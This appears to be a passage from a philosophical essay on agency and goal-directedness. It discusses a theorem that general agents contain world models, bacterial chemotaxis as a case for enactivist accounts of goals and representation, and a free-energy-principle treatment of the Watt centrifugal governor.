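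Etzioni objected to a different part of Brooks's programme in *Intelligence without Robots*. He agreed that researchers should study complete agents in real environments, but argued that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient for this. An operating system or a database is also a real environment, and experiments in it cost less and take less specialised skill. Brooks had insisted on bodies because simulations let researchers leave out the hard parts of perception and action. This worry has less force for an operating system that people use, because it is not a simulation. Brooks's slogan also applies there, because a program can reread a directory when needed instead of keeping a copy that goes out of date.

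### A theorem about agents with many goals

For three decades the argument rested mostly on examples. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) offer a proof in *General agents contain world models*, which names Brooks's view as one of its targets. They show that the choices of any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals contain an accurate model of how its environment responds to actions.

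The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent sees the current state completely, and that at least two actions are available. Each action leads to the possible next states with fixed probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal as input and always makes the same choice given the same goal and history.

A goal here is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between sequences. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth *n* of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

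Let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to a particular next state, and let P̂ be the estimate recovered from the agent's choices. Then, for *n* greater than 1:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The recovery works by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose an experimenter wants to know how often a sticky door opens when the agent pushes it. The agent can aim for the door to open at most 60 times in 100 pushes, or more than 60 times. A competent agent picks the more likely result. The experimenter then varies the threshold to find where the agent's choice switches. If it switches at about 70, the door opens on roughly 70 per cent of pushes. The agent never states this number, but it has to be sensitive to it to choose well.

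The bound shrinks with depth the way an opinion poll's error shrinks with the number of people asked. For a transition with a probability of one half and an agent with a failure rate of 10 per cent, the error is at most about 0.11 at depth 51 and 0.03 at depth 501. For a rare event with a true probability of 0.01, the bound at depth 51 is about 0.02, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent may have learned nothing useful about that event.

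The theorem does not cover agents that pursue only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues prove that if every goal must be achieved by the very next action, even a perfect agent's choices place no limits on any of the probabilities. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. If it pushes the door rather than pulling it, pushing might work nine times in ten or only one time in five. In a longer task, it must compare whole courses of action, such as trying a repair several times or looking for an engineer, and that comparison depends on the actual probabilities.

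The theorem does not apply to Herbert, for the simpler reason that nobody could give it a different goal. It therefore does not count against (C), but it does count against the stronger claim that the world can always serve as its own model. The agent in the theorem sees the complete current state of its surroundings at every step, which is all that Brooks promises in his slogan, and it must still have learned what its actions will lead to. For example, it can see that a door is closed, but not how often the door will stick.

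The result is also harder to dismiss as an observer's interpretation than the regulator theorems in the previous section. Richens and colleagues point out that one can ascribe beliefs and preferences even to an agent that acts at random. Their procedure, however, recovers the environment's true probabilities, so an outsider can check its output against the environment.

They claim only that the model is encoded in the agent's policy, meaning its full set of choices across goals and situations. The proof does not show that the agent uses the model to plan, and no single internal state has to stand for the door. The theorem therefore establishes that the information is there, but not that the agent has a representation in the strict sense. It also does not explain where goals come from, because it assumes an agent that accepts them as inputs.

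The assumptions are demanding, but the result seems to hold when they are relaxed somewhat. Richens and colleagues trained agents in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. At every goal depth tested, the agents failed completely at some goals. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their surroundings and to those that choose partly at random. It also shows that less general agents contain enough information to recover a model.

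Engineers now build robots both with and without an explicit world model. Some train a single large network to turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements, with no separate model of the world. This resembles Brooks's approach, except that the network learns its responses from data, while Brooks's robots had theirs designed layer by layer. The network may also have learned an implicit model or even a way of planning. Other engineers train an explicit world model to predict the results of the robot's actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes growing interest in this approach. It notes that "world model" can mean anything from a predictor of the next state to a video generator, and that such a model need not capture every aspect of the environment. A robot that follows written instructions also differs from Herbert in a way that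 matters for goals, because its operator can switch it from cans to cups by changing a word.

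## The bacterium and the enactive account of goals

Herbert's motors and batteries would have run just as well if it had never found a can, so a failed trip mattered only to the people who built it. A bacterium that fails to find food starves, and enactivists think goals originate in this dependence of survival on success. Their favourite example is *Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium about two thousandths of a millimetre long, which swims towards sugars and other nutrients. Biologists call this kind of movement chemotaxis.

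### How the cell climbs a gradient

*E. coli* swims by rotating long filaments called flagella. When its motors turn counter-clockwise, the cell "runs" in a nearly straight line for about a second. When they switch to clockwise, it tumbles for about a tenth of a second and ends up facing a roughly random direction. The cell cannot aim at food, but it tumbles less often while the concentration of a chemical attractant is rising. Runs up the gradient therefore last longer than runs down it, and the cell drifts towards the source. Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, point out that one cell's path can look aimless and that the pattern is clear only in a population. Wherever the cells start, most end up where the attractant is concentrated, so their behaviour is goal-directed in a statistical sense.

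The cell compares the present concentration of attractant with that of a few seconds ago, because it is too short to compare the concentrations at its two ends reliably. Attractant molecules bind to receptor proteins in its membrane. An unbound receptor stimulates an enzyme that activates a messenger protein, and the messenger makes the motors turn clockwise. Binding makes the enzyme less active, so the cell keeps running. *How Signals Are Heard during Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Bren and Eisenbach, 2000) describes how the cell integrates the signals from its various receptors to control the motors.

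A slower process then cancels the effect of binding. One enzyme attaches small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to the receptors, and another removes them. Methyl groups make a receptor more active, and the second enzyme removes them faster when the receptors are active. After the attractant increases, methyl groups therefore accumulate until the receptors return to their usual activity. This takes a few seconds, during which the cell tumbles less.

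Two simplified equations show how this amounts to a comparison:

A = m − L

dm/dt = k(A₀ − A)

A is the activity of the receptors, which promotes tumbling, and A₀ is its usual level. L is the amount by which the attractant reduces that activity, and it grows roughly with the logarithm of the attractant's concentration. The effect of methylation is m, and k is the rate at which methylation adjusts. If L stays constant, A returns to A₀, so the cell tumbles at its usual rate whether the solution is weak or strong. If k is one third per second and the cell swims up a gradient in which L rises by 0.1 every second, A settles 0.3 below A₀ and tumbles become rarer. During this climb, m equals A₀ plus the value L had three seconds earlier, so A depends on how much L has changed since then.

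None of this gives the cell a representation of where food is. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) notes that a bacterium has no access to its own movements through space, so it registers a gradient only as a quantity that rises and falls. The best candidate for an internal goal in the equations is A₀, because it could change while the rest stayed the same. But changing A₀ would change how often the cell tumbles everywhere, not which chemical it moves towards. Removing one kind of receptor changes what the cell seeks, but it also leaves the cell unable to detect the chemical it no longer seeks. Detecting and seeking are the same process in the bacterium, unlike in a mouse, which could come to avoid oats and still know where they are.

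### From self-production to goals

Enactivists nevertheless hold that the cell has a goal, and their argument starts from how it stays alive. In the 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described a living cell as a network of chemical reactions that produces its own parts, including the membrane that holds the reactions together. They called this self-production autopoiesis and at first denied that it involved any purpose. Barrett's *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory* traces the change of view to a 2002 paper in which Andreas Weber and Varela drew on the philosopher Hans Jonas to interpret self-production as purposive.

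The new reading relies on what enactivists call precariousness. A rock persists if nothing disturbs it, but the reactions in a cell run down unless other reactions in the network keep them going. The cell has to keep taking in matter and energy to exist, so there is always something it needs to do, and it can fail. This need also makes some chemicals matter to it. Sugar, for example, is food only for an organism whose metabolism can use it. In Thompson's (2011) explanation, bacteria swim up a sucrose gradient because sucrose is food for them and more of it is better than less.

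Thompson adds that self-production alone does not justify the word "better". A cell either keeps its network going or does not, and this all-or-nothing condition does not rank one living state above another. A self-sustaining, precarious system also need not adjust to its conditions. A candle flame's heat vaporises the wax that feeds it, but the flame does nothing different when the wax runs low.

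In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, Di Paolo (2005) supplied the missing condition, which he called adaptivity. An adaptive system distinguishes tendencies that bring it closer to the limits of what it can survive from those that take it further away, and it acts to turn the first kind into the second. Suppose a cell dies when its energy store falls below 10 units. If the store is at 40 and falling by 2 a second, the cell is still viable but will reach that limit in 15 seconds. An adaptive cell responds to the fall before then, for example by swimming elsewhere.

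### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran and colleagues built these ideas into a definition of an agent, with three conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient.

Individuality is the condition that a system defines the boundary between itself and its surroundings, rather than an observer doing so. A cell meets this condition by producing its own membrane and the reactions inside it. A gas in a bottle does not, because the bottle holds the gas together. The governor and Herbert also fail the condition, because people made their parts and decided which parts belonged to them.

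The second condition is interactional asymmetry, which means that the system is an active source of what happens between it and its surroundings. This is harder to define than it looks. It cannot require that the system supply the energy, because a gliding bird acts while the wind carries it. Nor can it require that the system dominate the course of events, because a diver falls under gravity just as someone who slips off a cliff does. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore define asymmetry by control over the terms of the interaction:

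dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S), for a limited time

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they affect each other. The first two equations would also fit van Gelder's account of the governor and the engine as coupled systems. In the third, the agent sometimes changes p, one of the conditions in Q. The diver does this by jumping, and the bacterium by reversing its motors. The governor's gearing and arm length stay fixed.

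The remaining condition, normativity, requires the system to regulate the interaction according to a norm that comes from its own organisation. Parkinson's tremors come from a person's own body but serve no such norm, so they are not actions. A kitten needs to stay at a certain temperature, which is a norm of its own, but when its mother warms it, she does the regulating. A bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism meets all three conditions.

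Barandiaran and colleagues use "norm" and "goal" interchangeably for simple cases like this one. A goal in their sense is not an internal goal as described in the first section, because no separate state in the cell specifies survival, and nobody could give the cell a different goal without changing its organisation. Nor is it just a convenient way for observers to talk. In *The Problem of Meaning*, Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), who want to combine enactivism with the free energy principle, stress that the norm does not depend on anyone's perspective on the organism. Enactivism is thus realist about goals but does without internal goals. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) contrasts the goals of such systems with equilibria. A marble comes to rest at the bottom of a bowl, but a cell that reached chemical equilibrium would be dead.

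### Swimming towards a useless sugar

In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler published experiments that are awkward for this account. He found that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it cannot metabolise, such as fucose, which resembles galactose closely enough to attract the cell. It ignores other chemicals that it metabolises extensively. Some mutants no longer swam towards a chemical but could still use it as food. Chemicals with similar structures competed with one another as attractants, as expected if they bind to the same receptor. Adler concluded that the receptors detect the chemicals themselves, not the benefit of consuming them.

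Adler's cells resemble the mouse that keeps returning to an empty pantry. In a gradient of fucose, the recurring outcome is that the cells reach a high concentration of fucose, which binds to their receptor but gives them no food.

Supporters of teleosemantics hold that the content of an internal state depends on its function, which usually means the past effect that explains why organisms still have it. Ruth Millikan looks at the part of the organism that uses a signal and asks what had to be true for that use to help. In *E. coli* the motors use the signal from the receptors. Swimming on in response to it helped the cell's ancestors when it led them to food, so the signal means something like "more food this way", which is false in a gradient of fucose. Nicholas Shea, who defends a related theory, also allows functions to come from learning or from a contribution to the organism's persistence.

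It is hard to say why the signal means "food" and not "galactose" or "something that binds to this receptor". If it means the last of these, the cell in the fucose gradient makes no mistake. Millikan can answer that binding alone never kept a bacterium alive, so it does not explain why the mechanism survived. That is a good reason to prefer "food", although it relies on a fact about evolution that does not affect what the cell does next.

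An enactivist can also call the swim towards fucose a failure by the standard of the cell's own survival, without saying that a signal was false. But Adler's result is a problem for the enactive idea of adaptivity. Thompson requires an adaptive organism to regulate itself in relation to conditions that it "registers" as improving or deteriorating. If only the receptors control the swimming, the cell registers the amount of a chemical but not whether its metabolism is doing better. This is a bigger problem for Barandiaran and colleagues, who say in a footnote that a subsystem regulating by a fixed norm, whatever the agent's state, acts on the agent like an external constraint. Adler's receptors would be such a subsystem. Barrett finds the enactive definition of value ambiguous, and in this case it is unclear whether a chemical has value for the cell because it helps the cell survive or because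 the cell responds to that help.

### Steering by metabolism

The best enactive reply is that Adler's conclusion does not hold for all chemotaxis. Egbert and colleagues review the evidence. In the soil bacterium *Azospirillum brasilense*, chemicals that imitate a food but are useless to the cell do not attract it, and blocking the metabolism of one food stops the cell from seeking that food but not others. Even in *E. coli*, chemotaxis towards oxygen, proline and succinate depends on metabolism. Adler had reported that glycerol, which *E. coli* can metabolise, did not attract the bacterium, but later researchers found that glycerol did attract it at similar concentrations.

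Egbert and colleagues also built a simulation to find out how much a cell could do without receptors. In each simulated cell, a single reaction used a material and a source of energy to make a catalyst that sped up its own production. The more catalyst the cell contained, the more likely it was to tumble. A starving cell therefore moved about at random, while a well-fed one tumbled on the spot. Unlike *E. coli* climbing a gradient, a cell using this "selective stopping" does not compare past and present conditions.

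They placed 100 such cells evenly across a square environment, and the cells gathered where the two resources were concentrated. When a second pair of resources was available everywhere, the cells were already well fed and mostly stayed where they were. In another experiment, the cells gathered around two different food sources. Halfway through, the researchers added a chemical that stopped the cells from metabolising one of the foods, and the cells left that source but not the other. A metabolic poison repelled the cells, though they could detect it only by its effect on the reaction. The cells also began to seek a chemical they had previously ignored after they picked up another substance that let them use it.

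Given these results, the enactive account predicts that if metabolism controls the movement, changing what the cell can metabolise will change where it goes, even when the chemicals around it stay the same. A theory based only on receptors would need an extra receptor or special pathway to explain each case. Bechtel's main reason for calling the governor's arm angle a representation does not apply to the simulated cell, because the product of metabolism acts on the motor directly and nothing has to stand in for metabolism.

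The simulation shows only that such a cell could exist. Egbert and colleagues say they did not model the actual mechanism in any bacterium. They suggest that fumarate, a product of metabolism that makes the motors of *E. coli* more likely to turn clockwise, might play the role of the catalyst, but this still needs an experimental test. Metabolism can also influence chemotaxis without making it more useful. According to *Control of the receptor for galactose taxis in Salmonella typhimurium*, *Salmonella*, a relative of *E. coli*, responds more strongly to galactose after exposure to fucose, a sugar that is useless to it, but not after exposure to galactose itself. The amount of free galactose inside the cell appears to set the number of receptors, and a normal cell consumes galactose before it accumulates.

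Real cells probably need to respond to both their surroundings and their metabolism. Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial chemotaxis*, compared simple simulated cells that responded to only one or the other, and found that each kind could fail to prolong its own survival. A simple switch was enough to combine the two kinds of control. The enactive account explains why *E. coli* is better off with some chemicals than with others, and it also explains why the cell swims as it does in response to some of them. The receptors explain its swimming in response to fucose, and the cell's survival is only the standard by which we judge that swimming a failure.

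### Directedness without content

The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin reject representation in bacteria for a different reason. They say a state has content if there is a condition under which it is true or false. Receptor activity varies with the concentration of galactose, but a correlation is neither true nor false. Their "hard problem of content" is to explain how any natural process could turn such a correlation into content.

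Hutto and Myin think that teleosemantics fails to explain content. Natural selection can explain why *E. coli* responds to galactose and why the response goes wrong with fucose, but it does not follow that the receptors' activity represents food truly or falsely. A heart that stops pumping also fails to do what evolution selected it for, but nobody would call it false. Hutto and Myin keep the evolutionary explanation of what the response is directed at, but drop the claim that the response represents it. They call this directedness without content. In their view, content arises only with shared practices, such as language, in which people can correct one another.

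This seems enough for the fucose case. We predict the same swimming and identify the same cause whether we say that the signal falsely indicates food or that the response no longer brings the benefit for which it evolved. A teleosemanticist can reply that, in a simple organism, "falsely" just means that the response no longer brings that benefit. The dispute is then about whether a standard of success is already a standard of truth, which no experiment on the cell could settle.

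Hutto and Myin also differ from the tradition that began with Varela, which describes a cell as making sense of its surroundings. They suspect that talk of "sense" and "meaning" reintroduces content. They named this tradition "autopoietic enactivism". Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) consider the label potentially misleading because adaptivity and other later ideas extend the original theory or even depart from it.

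The deeper difference is over what sets the standard of success. Hutto and Myin, like Millikan, base it on the organism's ancestry, while Varela's successors base it on what the organism needs to maintain itself now. Suppose chemists built a cell from scratch that maintained itself and swam towards its food. It would have no ancestors, so nothing in it would have an evolved function, but it would meet the three conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues. A chemical that no ancestor encountered raises the same issue in a natural cell. In *Behavioral metabolution*, Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo argue that metabolism can evaluate such a chemical immediately, through its effect on the cell. The enactive view has an advantage here because it explains why the chemical is already good for the cell before selection has had time to act.

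### Is methylation a memory?

Methylation is the strongest candidate for a representation in *E. coli* because it seems to store information about the past. Biologists often describe it as a memory. WSU News, for example, announced a lecture by Gerald Hazelbauer, a former student of Adler's, titled "Knowing Where You Are and Where You've Been: How Bacteria Sense and Remember". Favela and Machery's survey is a reason not to rely on such vocabulary, but the equations above support calling methylation a memory. During a steady climb, m follows the concentration of three seconds earlier, and the cell uses it to control whether it tumbles.

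Altering the state also has the expected effect. Mutants that cannot remove methyl groups have too many of them and tumble almost constantly, as if the concentration had been much higher a moment before. Mutants that cannot add methyl groups hardly tumble at all. The firing pin passed this kind of test too, but methylation, unlike the pin or the governor's arms, has the job of preserving the effect of a concentration that the receptors can no longer sense. The delay in the governor's arms is a drawback, whereas the bacterium needs its delay, because if methylation adjusted instantly, A would always equal A₀ and the cell could not detect a gradient.

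An enactivist might reply that many things, such as a worn tyre, bear traces of their past without representing it. That is true, but a tyre does not use its wear to compare one road with another. A better reply is that chemotaxis does not always need such a memory. Goldstein and Soyer (2007), in *Chemotaxis mediated by non-adaptive dynamics*, studied cells whose receptors do not adjust in this way. They let simulated signalling pathways evolve and found that selective stopping arose fairly easily, while climbing by comparison evolved only under special conditions. The result counts against the claim that every bacterium must represent past concentrations, but enactivists still have to account for the mechanism that *E. coli* has.

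Methylation can therefore reasonably be called a representation, even on the stricter reading that excluded the governor's arms. Hutto and Myin would still deny that it has content, because they hold that no amount of useful correlation is enough, but this objection has no force for someone who accepts that function can determine what a state stands for. The claim is modest, because methylation stands for a single quantity over a few seconds and the cell can use it only for the next tumble. It also barely affects the enactive account of goals, because methylation stands for how much attractant there was and doesn't specify how much there should be.

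### Goals that work against survival

Some strains of *E. coli* produce a toxin that kills competing bacteria, and the cells burst when they release it. If goals come from self-maintenance, it is hard to see how an organism could have a goal that destroys it. A theory based on evolution can easily explain the behaviour, because the toxin helps surviving relatives that carry the same genes. An enactivist could treat the whole colony as the system that maintains itself, but would then have to show that the colony meets the condition of individuality, and accept that the cell in its last act follows the colony's norm and not its own.

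In animals with nervous systems, enactivists can appeal to more than metabolism to explain goals. Under Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, an agent's behaviour need only help maintain some of the processes that constitute the agent, which can include patterns of brain activity, habits and social practices. Kiverstein and colleagues similarly describe patterns of sensing and moving that sustain themselves. For example, each cigarette a smoker has strengthens the craving that leads to the next, so the habit sustains itself while it damages the body. The smoker then has two conflicting norms, one from the habit and one from the body, and neither requires a stored picture of an outcome.

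The enactive account works less well for a prisoner who goes on hunger strike to change a law. The prisoner will stop as soon as the law changes, and so is not maintaining a habit of refusing food. An enactivist can say that the strike sustains the prisoner's identity as a member of a political movement. That may be true, but it could equally be true of a strike for some other law. To explain why only a change to this law would end the strike, we have to mention an outcome that does not yet exist and that the prisoner could give up while otherwise remaining the same person. Aiming at such an outcome is much closer to having an internal goal than anything *E. coli* does.

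## The governor described by the free energy principle

Enactivists and defenders of internal representations both claim support from the free energy principle. The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed it as a single account of brains, cells and anything else that stays distinct from its surroundings. According to the principle, a bacterium swimming towards food and a prisoner on hunger strike are both making their sensations less surprising, in a technical sense. Baltieri and colleagues, whose model supplied the equations used earlier, also described the governor using this principle. Nobody disputes how the governor works, so it is a good test of how much such a description reveals about what is inside a system.

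### Surprise and free energy

An organism can survive only in a limited range of conditions. For example, human body temperature is usually around 37 degrees, so a reading of 37 is probable and a reading of 10 is extremely improbable. Surprise measures this improbability:

surprise = −ln p(y)

Here y is an observation and p(y) is its probability for that kind of organism. An observation with a probability of one half has a surprise of 0.69, and one with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprise of 6.9. Being surrounded by water has low surprise for a fish and very high surprise for a cat.

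An organism that keeps its surprise low stays within the conditions it can survive, but it cannot calculate surprise directly. Its sensations have hidden causes, and to find p(y) it would have to add up the probability of y under every possible cause. The theory therefore uses a more manageable quantity, variational free energy. This depends on a generative model, p(y, x), which gives the probability of each combination of observation y and hidden cause x, and on q(x), the current estimate of how probable each cause is:

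F = Σ q(x) ln [q(x) / p(y, x)] = −ln p(y) + D

D measures how far the estimate is from the one Bayes' theorem gives for that observation, which is the best available. D is never negative, so free energy is never lower than surprise. This is why minimising free energy is described as minimising a "bound" on surprise.

*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) introduces this kind of inference with a shopper who knocks on a watermelon to find out whether it is ripe. Suppose that half of all watermelons are ripe, and that 80 per cent of ripe ones and 20 per cent of unripe ones sound resonant. A resonant sound then has a probability of one half and a surprise of 0.69. If the shopper hears it and still thinks the chance of ripeness is 50 per cent, the free energy is 0.92. Raising the estimate to 80 per cent, as Bayes' theorem requires, lowers the free energy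 to 0.69. No other estimate can lower it further, because D is now zero.

To reduce free energy beyond that point, an organism has to change what it observes. Bruineberg, in *Active Inference and the Primacy of the ‘I Can’*, gives the example of a person under a scalding shower. The person can correctly conclude that the water is too hot, but being scalded is still improbable for a healthy human, so free energy stays high until the person turns the tap. In active inference, the person "expects" comfortable water and acts to make that true. Bruineberg compares the brain to a "crooked scientist" who is committed to the theory "I am alive" and manipulates the world to keep it true.

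On this account, a goal is an expectation that the organism acts to fulfil when the evidence contradicts it. A person's expectation of being at a comfortable temperature would be an internal goal, in the sense defined at the start, if one state in the brain specified that temperature and an experimenter could change that state alone. The mathematics does not guarantee that such a state exists.

### Markov blankets

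The principle also needs a way to distinguish a system from its surroundings. Friston drew this distinction with the Markov blanket, a concept that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1988 for reasoning about networks of probabilities.

Bruineberg and colleagues explain the Markov blanket with a burglar alarm that responds to movement and sometimes to power surges. The movement may come from a burglar or a neighbour's cat. Another neighbour, John, phones the owner when he hears the alarm, but he has tinnitus and sometimes phones when it is silent. To estimate whether John will phone, the owner needs to know only the state of the alarm and of John's tinnitus. Once the owner knows both, learning that there was a burglar doesn't change the estimate. The alarm and the tinnitus are the Markov blanket of John's phone call.

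In Friston's use of the idea, a blanket b separates a system's internal states i from the external states e:

p(i | b, e) = p(i | b)

Anyone who knows the blanket states learns nothing more about the internal states by looking at the external ones. Friston divides the blanket into sensory states, through which the surroundings affect the system, and active states, through which the system affects its surroundings. In a cell, the membrane plays both roles. One could divide the governor similarly, with the arms as internal states, the spindle as the sensory state, the valve as the active state, and the engine and its load as external states.

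### From free energy to the engine's equation

Baltieri and colleagues treat the governor as an agent that observes the angle of its own arms and tries to keep it steady by adjusting the valve. Engineers would normally say that it steadies the engine's speed, but the two descriptions are interchangeable because each steady arm angle corresponds to one speed. The supposed generative model has two equations:

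ψ = x + z

x′ = −α(x − ψ₀) + w

The observed arm angle is ψ, and x is the hidden state of the engine that produces it. In the first equation, the observation equals the hidden state plus noise, z. In the second, the hidden state returns to the steady angle ψ₀ at a rate α, apart from random fluctuations, w. As before, ψ₀ depends on the load.

If both kinds of noise follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), the free energy is approximately

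F ≈ ½[π₁(ψ − μ)² + π₂(μ′ + α(μ − ψ₀))² − ln(π₁π₂)]

Here μ is the agent's best estimate of the hidden state, and μ′ is its estimate of how fast that state is changing. The precisions π₁ and π₂ represent how reliable the observation and the expected return to ψ₀ are in the model. Each is 1 divided by the variance of the corresponding noise. The first squared term measures the mismatch between the observation and the estimate, and the second measures the mismatch between the estimate and the model's prediction.

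Suppose that ψ₀ is 1.05 radians (60 degrees), as it was under the lighter load, and that a disturbance has lifted the arms to 1.13 radians. Let π₁ be 100, which corresponds to typical noise of 0.1 radians. Whether the agent reduces the mismatch by changing its estimate or by changing the angle depends on α. If α and π₂ are both 1 and μ′ is 0, the estimate with the lowest free energy is about 1.13, so the agent just changes its estimate to match the angle it observes. If α is 1,000, the estimate stays at 1.05, and the agent can reduce the mismatch only by acting.

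The first assumption in the derivation is that α is very large. The estimate μ then settles at ψ₀ almost immediately, and the second squared term disappears. Apart from a constant, what remains is

½π₁(ψ − ψ₀)² = ½ × 100 × (1.13 − 1.05)² = 0.32

If action brings the arms down to 1.09 radians, this error term falls to 0.08, and it reaches zero at 1.05. The agent reduces it by changing its action a at the rate

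da/dt = −r c π₁(ψ − ψ₀)

where r is a learning rate and c is the effect of the action on the angle.

The second assumption concerns the constants. Baltieri and colleagues set r to 1, c to sin ψ₀ and π₁ to k/I. Here k is the torque constant from the earlier equations, and I is the flywheel's moment of inertia, a measure of how hard it is to speed up or slow down. The result is

da/dt = −(k/I) sin ψ₀ (ψ − ψ₀)

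Ordinary mechanics leads to the same expression. The net torque on the flywheel is k cos ψ − G, where G is the load, and it is zero when the angle is ψ₀. For a small departure from that angle, the cosine changes by about −sin ψ₀ (ψ − ψ₀). Dividing the resulting torque by I gives

dω/dt = −(k/I) sin ψ₀ (ψ − ψ₀)

This is the linearised equation for the engine's speed ω, which holds close to the steady state. In the example, k/I is 100, and both equations give a rate of about −6.9. An engineer would say that the flywheel is losing speed at 6.9 radians per second every second, whereas on the free energy reading an agent is correcting a prediction error.

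The second assumption sets the constants to the values that produce the match, which makes the match less remarkable. The derivation also recovers only the equation for the engine, and the motion of the arms still has to come from ordinary mechanics. Under the heavier load, the agent's "expected" angle becomes 0.93 radians, but nothing in the governor has updated an expectation. The new angle comes from applying the same condition, cos ψ₀ = G/k, to the new load.

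### Whose model is it?

Baltieri and colleagues conclude that the generative model belongs to the observer. They call it a "category mistake" to look for the model inside the governor, because the noise terms express the observer's uncertainty and the observer chose to make α large. They compare this to Coulomb's law. A physicist uses the distance between two electrons to calculate the electric force between them, but the electrons do not measure the distance or calculate anything.

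They also point out that one could reverse the roles and treat the engine as an agent that acts to control what it observes of the governor. This is a strong reason not to read the description literally, because if it showed that the governor had expectations, it would show the same about the engine. They suggest that Barandiaran and colleagues' condition of interactional asymmetry might offer a principled way to choose between the two, but the governor does not meet it.

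The derivation therefore shows that a system can fit a free energy description without containing a generative model. Baltieri and colleagues conclude that generative models in general are tools for an observer, not internal representations. The governor example is not enough to establish that general conclusion, because a brain might contain a model even though a governor does not.

Some research treats this as an empirical question. Bruineberg and colleagues describe a study by Parr and others (2019), who compared several generative models that the brain might use to direct the eyes. Parr's team recorded magnetic signals from the brain along with eye movements, and scored each model by how well it predicted both, with a penalty for complexity. Such a study involves the scientists' own model and the one they attribute to the brain, and the attribution is a claim that can turn out to be false.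 A good score would not prove that the brain uses the model, but neural recordings can favour one proposal over another.

### Rival readings of generative models

*Modelling ourselves* (Pezzulo and Sims, 2021) describes how philosophers have reached opposite conclusions from the same mathematics. Jakob Hohwy starts from the blanket, which he sees as the boundary between the mind that represents and the world it represents. He argues that the brain receives sensory evidence but has no direct access to its causes, so it has to infer and represent them. But many simple things are cut off from their surroundings in this sense. The governor's arms, for example, respond to the load only through the spindle, and that gives us no reason to say that they represent the load.

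Paweł Gładziejewski argues instead from structure: a generative model guides action successfully because the relations among its parts match those among things in the environment, as the lines on a map match the layout of streets. A prediction error can then show that the model has misrepresented something. This account is close to Ramsey's example of a rat with an inner map, and it sets a higher standard than Hohwy's argument. The governor has only a single angle that corresponds to a single speed, and no map of the engine.

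Andy Clark also accepts representations, but he thinks they serve to guide action and need not portray the world in full. Someone catching a ball, for instance, might need to track how the ball's image moves but not its position in three-dimensional space. Clark allows generative models to range from rich to very sparse, which makes his view plausible for many animals. However, a sufficiently sparse "model" is hard to distinguish from the links between sensors and motors in Brooks's robots.

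Enactivists accept the mathematics but reject the representational interpretation of it. Bruineberg and his colleagues compare an organism and its environment to two coupled pendulums that synchronise. One could describe each pendulum as a model that predicts the other, but this explains nothing that the physics of coupling does not. They also question whether accuracy matters as much as representationalists suppose. An agent in active inference has to expect its goal to come about, even when the evidence is against it. In the governor's derivation, the estimated arm angle stays at 1.05 radians while the actual angle is 1.13. This estimate would be a bad belief about the angle, but it would still work as a goal.

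Pezzulo and Sims reply that a pendulum cannot choose which other pendulum to synchronise with. An animal that plans has to compare the results of actions it has not taken, and nothing in its present surroundings corresponds to those results. Michael Kirchhoff and others try to answer this with "adaptive active inference", in which an organism selects among possible futures. But according to Pezzulo and Sims, Kirchhoff and his colleagues do not explain how an organism could select among futures without representing them. This gap is serious, and Clark and Toribio's "representation-hungry" problems exposed the same one in Brooks's programme.

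Maxwell Ramstead and others take a position between these two camps. They deny that the generative model is a representation, but they accept that the estimate q may resemble its target closely enough to guide action. They regard this estimate as enactive because the organism forms it by acting rather than by passively receiving information. The governor lacks even this candidate for a representation. When α is very large, the estimate μ equals ψ₀ and drops out of the equations, so no separate part of the device has to carry it.

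Some supporters of the principle say that an organism *is* a model of its environment, rather than merely *having* one. Pezzulo and Sims give the example of robots that can walk with no controller because their bodies are shaped to take advantage of gravity. An engineer could learn something about gravity by studying the robots' legs, but the robots do not use their legs as a source of information about it. Being a model in this sense therefore does not amount to having a representation.

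van Es (2020), in *Living models or life modelled?*, defends instrumentalism. He distinguishes between models that scientists use to gain knowledge and models that organisms use to find their way in the world, and argues that those in the free energy principle are of the first kind. An organism that stays alive looks as if it is minimising free energy, but it need not be tracking any such quantity. This fits the governor perfectly.

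Pezzulo and Sims argue that the principle exposes what each side already assumed about representation, and they do not try to settle the dispute. They distinguish four criteria: whether a state is separate from what it represents, whether the two have a similar structure, what the state is about, and whether the system can use it when the thing it represents is absent. The arm angle is separate from the engine's speed and carries the information needed for control, which may be enough for someone who shares Clark's view, but it fails the stricter test of use in the engine's absence. Van Gelder and Bechtel could accept every line of the derivation and still disagree about whether the arms represent the engine's speed, which supports Pezzulo and Sims's argument.

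### The charge of literalism

Kirchhoff doubts that generative models are representations, but he also rejects instrumentalism, the view that the free energy principle is merely a useful fiction. In *The Literalist Fallacy & the Free Energy Principle*, Kirchhoff, Kiverstein and Robertson argue that instrumentalists commit a "literalist fallacy" when they reason that, since no organism literally computes free energy, the theory does not describe organisms as they are. Scientific realism, the view that science aims to describe what the world is really like, has never required every part of a model to be literally true. Physicists learn about real slopes from frictionless planes, which do not exist. Free energy could likewise be an idealisation from which we can learn how organisms keep their surprise low.

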